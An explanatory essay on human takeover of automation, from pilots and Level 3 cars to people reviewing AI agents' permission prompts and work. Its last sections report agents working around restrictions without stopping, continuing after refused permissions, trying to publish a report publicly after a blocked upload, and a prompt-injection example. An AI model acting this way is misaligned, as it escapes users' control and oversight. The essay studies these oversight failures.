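A machine can also hand the work back on purpose from time to time. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people watched automated engine gauges in a flight simulation while doing two other jobs. For the first 40 minutes, they missed most of the automation's failures. Some of them then monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes. When the automation came back on, they caught significantly more failures than the others.

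This is one of the few remedies that improves monitoring itself, but the experiment lasted only 90 minutes, and the benefit might fade over time. People also pay for automation so that they don't have to do the job. Professional pilots, though, can be told to practise, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to encourage more flying by hand. This practice should include navigating without the computer, because the 747 pilots who flew well by hand still lost track of where they were.

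### Training for surprises

Since March 2019, American airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and other upsets (dangerous angles or speeds), and to fly by hand when airspeed readings are unreliable. The copilots of Air France 447 had never practised flying by hand at high altitude.

What pilots learn in training depends on whether they know what is coming. In a 2018 simulator study, Landman and colleagues gave some pilots unpredictable, varied exercises and others predictable versions. The first group handled an unexpected malfunction better afterwards. This fits Casner's finding that success in familiar drills does not carry over reliably to unfamiliar ones. It also creates a problem for airlines, because pilots come to expect a surprise that is in the syllabus every year.

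The test came soon after the training, so it can't show how long the advantage lasts. Research on other skills suggests it fades. In 1998, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues pooled 53 studies of what people retain when they don't practise. After more than a year, the average person performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than straight after training, below roughly 92% of freshly trained people. Performance fell more on thinking tasks than on physical ones. Most airline pilots go back to the simulator every six to twelve months, which should limit the loss.

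Drivers get no such refresher. They take over faster with practice, but almost all the evidence comes from repeated requests within one session. Nobody knows how much of that one-second improvement remains after six months without a request. Practice also didn't improve where drivers looked, so a practiced driver may take over quickly and still miss the car in the next lane.

### A car that stops by itself

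The strongest remedy is to allow for people who never respond to a takeover request. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It first covered speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, and the current version allows up to 130. Its term for a takeover request is "transition demand".

| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
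| 0 seconds | Give a visual signal plus a sound or vibration, suspend any film or other activity on its own screens, and keep driving |
| By 4 seconds | Step up the alert and add vibration |
| 10 seconds or later | Start a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| During the manoeuvre | Switch on the hazard lights and brake, normally no harder than 4 metres per second squared |
| At the end | Stand still until the driver acts |

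At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds between requesting a handover and starting to stop, and another 163 metres while braking. For a planned handover, such as at a motorway exit, it must therefore make the request at least 524 metres ahead. For an unexpected problem, such as roadworks, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem and still avoid any foreseeable collision in the meantime. If the car has a severe failure, it can start to stop immediately.

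The regulation also requires less driver monitoring than Level 2 systems use, because the car only has to check that the driver could respond. It looks for at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't find them, it warns the driver, and it requests a takeover at most 15 seconds later. A driver who falls asleep might therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the request and 55 before the car begins to stop.

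Several other rules address failures seen in earlier accidents. A driver who grabs the wheel after a takeover request gets control only if the car also confirms that they are paying attention, for instance by detecting that they are looking at the road or mirrors, or if they steer firmly enough to override this check. When the system switches off, it must not fall back to a lesser mode that keeps steering for the driver, which prevents one kind of mode confusion. Emergency braking must stay on, unlike in the Uber car. The regulation also allows, but does not require, the car to resist steering that would cause an imminent collision. This could have kept some of the drivers in Schnebelen's experiment from swerving into the car in their blind spot.

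A car that stops in its lane is a hazard to others, as the Honda in San Antonio was. Only some systems can change lanes to reach the hard shoulder, and pulling over can also go wrong. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres, because it had misidentified the type of collision.

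### Leaving out the driver

Some developers have decided not to rely on a person in the car. Google tested a motorway system on its own employees in the early 2010s and filmed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at speed. John Krafcik, who ran Google's sister company Waymo, said in 2017 that this was why the company gave up features that needed a driver to take over. Waymo now runs driverless taxis. According to CTV News, robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 vehicles.

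When a Waymo car's software can't confidently handle a situation, it can send remote staff a question, such as which lane is open, and then determine how to use the answer. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers and depends on a fast, reliable connection. The person who answers the car's question needs time to understand the situation, but if the car has already stopped or slowed safely, this delays the passengers but doesn't normally put them in danger.

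Remote staff can handle only so many requests at once, though, just as an operator can handle only so many alarms. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That is enough work for about eight people. If a power cut makes every car send ten requests an hour, the work takes more than 80 people. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights, requests to Waymo's staff piled up and stalled cars blocked some streets. Remote staff also can't help a car that misreads a scene without detecting the error, because it won't send a request.

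### Where Level 3 stands in late 2026

Carmakers have mostly withdrawn Level 3 from private cars in Europe and the United States, just as governments are finishing the rules for it. In Germany, Mercedes-Benz offered its Drive Pilot on motorways at up to 95 kilometres an hour. In America, it was the only system that let private owners look away from the road, Dnistran reported in January 2026 in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Mercedes has replaced it with an advanced Level 2 system. WardsAuto reports that the company is working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles (130 kilometres) an hour and is testing a driverless taxi in Abu Dhabi.

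BMW launched its Level 3 system in 2024 for €6,000. It worked only on motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour, which in practice meant traffic jams. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW dropped it because of limited customer benefit and weak demand. The replacement costs €1,450 and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 kilometres an hour, but they must keep watching the road (electrive, *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, 2026). Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

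The UN's vehicle standards forum approved wider rules in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* notes that the rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars on the road than on pass-or-fail tests. The rules are not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, which points to entry into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

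China is moving towards Level 3 under close control. It gave two models conditional permits in 2025, according to a Chinese newspaper report (蔺, 2026, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*). From 1 July 2027, a mandatory national standard will require Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver can take over. Volkswagen has received a permit to test Level 3 cars in Hefei and hopes to deliver them in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). An academic quoted by 蔺 expects Level 3 to reach scale by 2027, but the market research firm Counterpoint expects ordinary buyers to wait two or three more years (财闻, 2026, *机构：预计L3自动驾驶面向个人市场的开放，还将耗时2至3年*).

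### Is Level 3 worth having?

A car that stops by itself changes the arithmetic of handbacks. Suppose a car hands back $h$ times a year, the driver fails to respond in a share $n$ of cases, a share $s$ of automatic stops end in a crash, and the driver takes over but crashes in a share $b$. The expected number of crashes a year is

$$h\,(n s + b)$$

In an invented example, there are ten handbacks a year, drivers miss 2% of the requests ($n$), and 1% of takeovers end in a crash ($b$). Without an automatic stop, every missed request ends in a crash ($s = 1$), and the total is about 0.3 crashes a year. With a stop that lowers $s$ to 2%, the total is about 0.1, and nearly all of those crashes come from drivers who took over badly.

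If engineers cut the handbacks to one a year, and drivers who are out of practice miss 10% of requests and crash in 5% of takeovers, the total falls to about 0.05 crashes a year. The improvement is worth having, but crashes fall by only half while handbacks fall by 90%. The automatic stop prevents most of the harm caused by drivers' slower responses, but it doesn't help when they respond and then handle the takeover badly.

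The main argument against Level 3 is that nobody has solved the handover problem, which TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) calls "managed rather than solved". S&P Global also reports that early systems deactivated regularly, which annoyed customers. Frequent handbacks keep drivers in practice, but few people will pay €6,000 for a system that often hands back control.

BMW Group, however, claimed that Level 3 improves comfort and safety. Too few people bought it for crash rates to confirm or refute this. The better argument is that drivers look away from the road in Level 2 cars anyway, and Level 3 cars are designed to allow for it. After a takeover request, a Level 3 car has to keep driving for at least ten seconds, except in a severe failure, and stop if the driver doesn't respond.

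The retreat to hands-free Level 2 therefore seems to make handbacks less safe. The new BMW system allows hands-free driving at more than twice the old system's top speed, and drivers must notice any failure without a guaranteed warning. Level 2 is safer only if drivers keep watching the road, and the month-long studies suggest that many stop. Relying on a human fallback seems reasonable for Level 3 in slow motorway traffic, if the car has a well-tested automatic stop. The case is much weaker at 130 kilometres an hour, where a bad takeover is likely to do far more damage and a car stopped in its lane is in much greater danger from the traffic behind.

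## Do these findings apply to AI agents that escalate to people?

Findings about how well people understand what they are taking over mostly apply to AI agents, but findings about how fast people respond mostly don't. An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending emails. It escalates by passing a decision or task to a person. Agents can usually wait for an answer, so most of their users never face a deadline like a driver's seven seconds. But the person still has to work out what the agent has done so far and whether the next step is safe. In experiments from 2026, people often got this wrong even without a deadline.

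### How agents hand decisions to people

Agents most commonly escalate through a permission prompt, where the agent pauses before an action and a person allows or refuses it. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's agent for programmers, by default asked before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026 the company began to replace this default on its individual and team plans with an automated check that reviews each action and blocks risky ones, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

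Agents also ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's Claude model to sort 500,000 occasions when Claude Code stopped. In 35% of them, Claude Code offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% it asked for approval. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

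A failed task is closer to a traditional handback, because the person inherits half-finished work. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) lists reasons people step in. The agent may repeat the same useless action, overlook a requirement such as a price limit, or fail to operate a drop-down menu. The person then does a few steps by hand. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar fallback, and goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

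Software can also flag a transcript, the record of what an agent did, for a person to read. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Users can choose how closely to supervise an agent. Someone who approves each action is roughly in the position of a Level 3 driver, who acts on request. Someone who lets the agent run and interrupts when something looks wrong is in the position of a Level 2 driver, who must notice trouble without a prompt. Users move towards the second role as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

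### The settings compared

| Feature | Drivers, pilots and plant operators | People supervising AI agents | Do the older findings apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds in a car, sometimes hours in a plant | Usually as long as the person likes | They weaken |
| Can the machine wait? | Not in a moving car or aircraft | Usually | They weaken |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo a crash | People can undo most actions | They weaken, except for actions that nobody can undo |
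| Machines per person | Usually one | Often several | Findings from control rooms carry over |
| Real problems | Rare | Rare, among many harmless requests | They carry over |
| Knowledge of the work so far | Often poor | Often poor | They carry over |
| Practice | Too little | Plenty, but nearly all at saying yes | They reverse |
| Signal | Sometimes missing | Hard to miss, often hard to interpret | They weaken for noticing and carry over for understanding |

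Usage data support the row on reversibility, and experiments with AI agents are relevant to the last four rows. The rows on time, waiting and the number of machines rely mainly on analogy.

An agent that waits gives the person almost unlimited time. Its closest parallel is a reactor after an emergency shutdown. Agents that trade shares or defend a network can't safely wait, because the situation keeps changing while they pause. Even when waiting is safe, an agent that stops at midnight to ask a question does nothing until morning, which gives people a reason to approve actions in advance.

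Anthropic had Claude classify about a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) by customers' agents. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but the share of tasks that include an irreversible call could be much larger. If these calls were spread evenly, a task with 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower that figure. Almost half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of a file, so the share of irreversible calls may rise as agents move into other work.

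One person can also supervise several agents. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually opens three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. Suppose four agents each send a permission prompt every minute, and the person takes 16 seconds to answer each one. Answering them all would take 64 seconds of work every minute. In a control room, that rate of prompts would count as an alarm flood.

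### What people approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless. To test this, the company paid 1,053 people to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

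Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the decline that Mackworth found in people watching a clock hand. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

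The results also show that the testers would have added little to the automated check. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. A reviewer who saw only the doubtful cases might examine them more carefully, but those cases would also be more difficult to judge.

Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and the testers worked in a made-up project where they had nothing at stake. People might be more careful with their own files. The announcement also doesn't report how often the check blocks harmless commands, which matters because a check that blocked everything would catch every danger. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands got past it, though he agreed it was better than constantly asking people for approval.

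Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A user might reject a plan just because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger. But the difference suggests that people read more carefully when the decision concerns what they want done and comes up once per task instead of once per command.

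People do not necessarily become more careful when an agent asks them less often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned task, and the other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond it.

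| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Share of the seven extra actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and sends the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules beforehand: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules did worst because people seldom used them to decide anything. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the extra actions that came back to them. Those who decided on every action approved only 40% of the same seven extra actions. Yan compared whole arrangements, so the experiment can't show why writing rules made people more lenient. Perhaps they felt that the rules already protected them.

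An extra action isn't always a mistake. Most participants in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. But nearly half of those with rules also let it post publicly that they were travelling.

In practice, many people let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval for everything, so the agent didn't ask before acting. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information (some reports had both problems). These reports can't show how often automatic approval causes harm, because people don't file a report when it goes well.

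### Catching up with the agent's work

Even a careful reviewer may not be able to judge an action from the permission prompt. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of an agent that must send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads it to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks normal because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. A reviewer would have to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

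Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt, and each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
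| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, but each decision took about twice as long. It is less certain that arranging those facts helped, because the estimated benefit of 7.9 percentage points is also compatible with no benefit. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved the same number of requests, 7 of 30, with each of the two fullest prompts.

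Half the requests these volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to watch for them. The Anthropic testers saw only one unsafe request in a whole session and approved it 86% of the time. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to rarity, but its direction is consistent with older research on rare events.

Real prompts tend to resemble the worst one in the table. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in current products show the raw command on a single line, and some ask only whether to allow the action. A programmer who sees "python3 setup.py" learns almost nothing, because the script could contain anything. The pilots of Air France 447 got similarly unhelpful messages.

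More detail doesn't solve the problem by itself, because people also struggle to review complete records of an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once, as they said they would in real life. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a person was there to check. Participants found the agent's running commentary long and repetitive, and one said that after missing a point "it's hard for me to go back".

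In the last study, participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the evidence. People who spotted an error did so in about 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271. But overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%, and people who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The samples are small, but this gives reason to doubt that a better summary would solve the problem. Green check marks next to the requirements may have reassured people when the agent had wrongly marked a requirement as met.

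Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. This resembles the loss of understanding that Endsley and Kiris found in people who had watched a program make decisions.

Active supervision can help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which Hossain and colleagues mention, examines people who watched agents operate screens designed to manipulate users. Oversight helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

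Usage data contain one sign that experienced users keep watching. Anthropic found that these users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between messages), compared with 5% for newer users. The company interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when needed. That is plausible, but someone who has stopped approving steps also has more occasions to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to add missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These figures don't measure how often users catch a dangerous action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

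### An agent that flags and a person who reviews

When an agent flags its own risky actions, the result depends on the agent and the reviewer together. If the agent flags a share $f$ of $H$ harmful actions and the reviewer stops a share $r$ of those, the number that go ahead is

$$H(1 - f r)$$

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 100 harmful actions, flags 90 for a person to review and carries out the other 10. If the reviewer stops 95% of the flagged actions, four or five get through and 14 or 15 harmful actions go ahead in total, compared with 36 and 46 if the reviewer stops 60%.

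With the weaker reviewer, a much better agent hardly helps. If it flags 99 of the 100 harmful actions instead of 90, about 41 still go ahead. A developer who reports only that the agent flags 99% of harmful actions would omit nearly all the remaining risk.

In Yan's experiment, for example, the model that screened the assistant's actions sent all seven extra ones to the person, but people approved 46% of them.

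The reviewer's job is harder when the agent also flags harmless actions. Suppose the 100 harmful actions are scattered among 10,000, and the agent also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer gets 585 requests, of which 90 are harmful. At 33 seconds each, the median for the fullest display in Hossain's experiment, reviewing them takes more than five hours. At eight seconds each, roughly the pace of Yan's participants who had to allow or refuse every action, it takes under 80 minutes. A reviewer with other work to do will be tempted to work at the faster pace.

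### Agents that do not stop

Escalation works only if the agent stops. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and that in most of these cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. When an agent does this, the user gets no prompt to take over, which makes it a silent failure.

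An agent may also continue with a task after a person refuses its request. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several permission requests, and the agent tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limit they had tried to set. Agents are often supposed to look for another route when something blocks them, and auto mode relies on this, but it is difficult to tell a safer route from a way around the rule. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The automated check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

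### The mentor who is always ready

Some theorists have designed agents that are provably safe because they ask for help. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that weighs many possible models of how the world works. It considers just enough of the most probable models to cover a set share of its belief, such as 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst-case result across them. This makes it reluctant to try anything new, so at each step it may let a mentor, who could be a person, choose the action. It is more likely to do so when the mentor seems able to achieve much more than its own cautious plan.

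Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. They also prove a safety result. Take any event $E$ that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster, provided that a computer could recognise it within certain limits of time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

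$$1 - \frac{1 - \beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the weight that the agent initially gave the true model of the world, and $c_E$ is a constant that depends on the event. As $\beta$ approaches 1, this probability also approaches 1. But the guarantee doesn't cover actions that the mentor chooses, so designers have to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in general an agent either asks its mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the agent can learn from examples how its mentor decides, and can recognise when a new situation resembles an old one. It then needs help less and less often.

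*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that must also perform well. In one result, if a single number describes each situation, the number of questions the agent asks over $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Leaving out constants, the agent asks 1,000 questions in 10,000 steps, or one step in ten, and a million questions in 100 million steps, or one step in a hundred.

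The handback evidence casts doubt on the assumption that a mentor answers rare questions as well as frequent ones. Plaut and colleagues represent the mentor as a fixed rule that gives one action for each situation. They measure the agent against this rule making every decision, and they use the same rule to answer the agent's occasional questions. A real person who makes every decision stays in practice and knows what has just happened, but someone who gets one question a month may have neither advantage. Plaut and colleagues' examples of suitable mentors are a doctor who is ready to take over from AI surgeons and a backup driver in an autonomous car, which was the Uber operator's job in Tempe.

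Cohen and Hutter assume less. Their mentor may respond to everything that has happened so far, so their mathematics can allow for a person whose judgement gets worse with time. But the guarantee then gets worse too, because the agent only has to match what the mentor would achieve by that stage. They also point out that in a different kind of scheme, where the mentor watches and intervenes, the mentor may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster. The invoice file in Hossain's example shows how easily that can happen.

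The theorems still hold under their assumptions. A designer who wanted to rely on them could have the agent ask more often than it needs to, so that the mentor stays in practice. Ten minutes of manual work served a similar purpose in the 1996 experiment on engine gauges. But most developers want fewer questions. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

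### Is a driver the wrong comparison?

There is a good argument that research on cars and cockpits is of little relevance to AI agents. Most handback research studies people who have seconds to prevent an irreversible accident in a machine that cannot stop. A person reviewing an agent's work usually has none of these problems. They can put the decision off, ask the agent to explain, show it to a colleague, reread a complete record or undo the action afterwards. A second model can also check every action without getting tired, and in Anthropic's test it did far better than people.

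This is right about time, so takeover times and nuclear time curves should not be applied directly to agents. But many of the failures in cars, ships and plants had little to do with lack of time. The officers of the Royal Majesty went more than 33 hours without doubting the ship's position, and someone who thinks a request is routine won't ask a colleague or read the record, however much time they have.

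The experiments with agents support the same conclusion. Hossain's volunteers could take as long as they liked, but with the plainest prompt they spent a median of 16 seconds and approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The people checking finished work had about five minutes per answer, a complete record and a web browser, and still misjudged about a quarter of the answers.

Automated checks reduce the number of harmful actions by blocking the obvious dangers, but they leave the person with the cases they can't settle and no warning of the dangers they miss. This is the leftover job that Bainbridge described. The testers made six catches out of 116, which suggests that people are a poor backup for an automated check, at least when they see its misses among dozens of harmless prompts.

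Better prompts more than halved the share of unsafe requests that people approved, a larger effect than most alerts have had on drivers, so these findings do not show that human review of agents is hopeless. But the experiments were short, at about 11 minutes for Yan's participants, 20 for Hossain's and an hour for Grunde-McLaughlin's, and none of the participants reviewed agents for a living. A professional reviewer would know the work better and might have the authority to stop it, but would also see thousands of harmless requests for each harmful one, for months. The Uber operator and many Level 2 drivers stopped watching under similar conditions.
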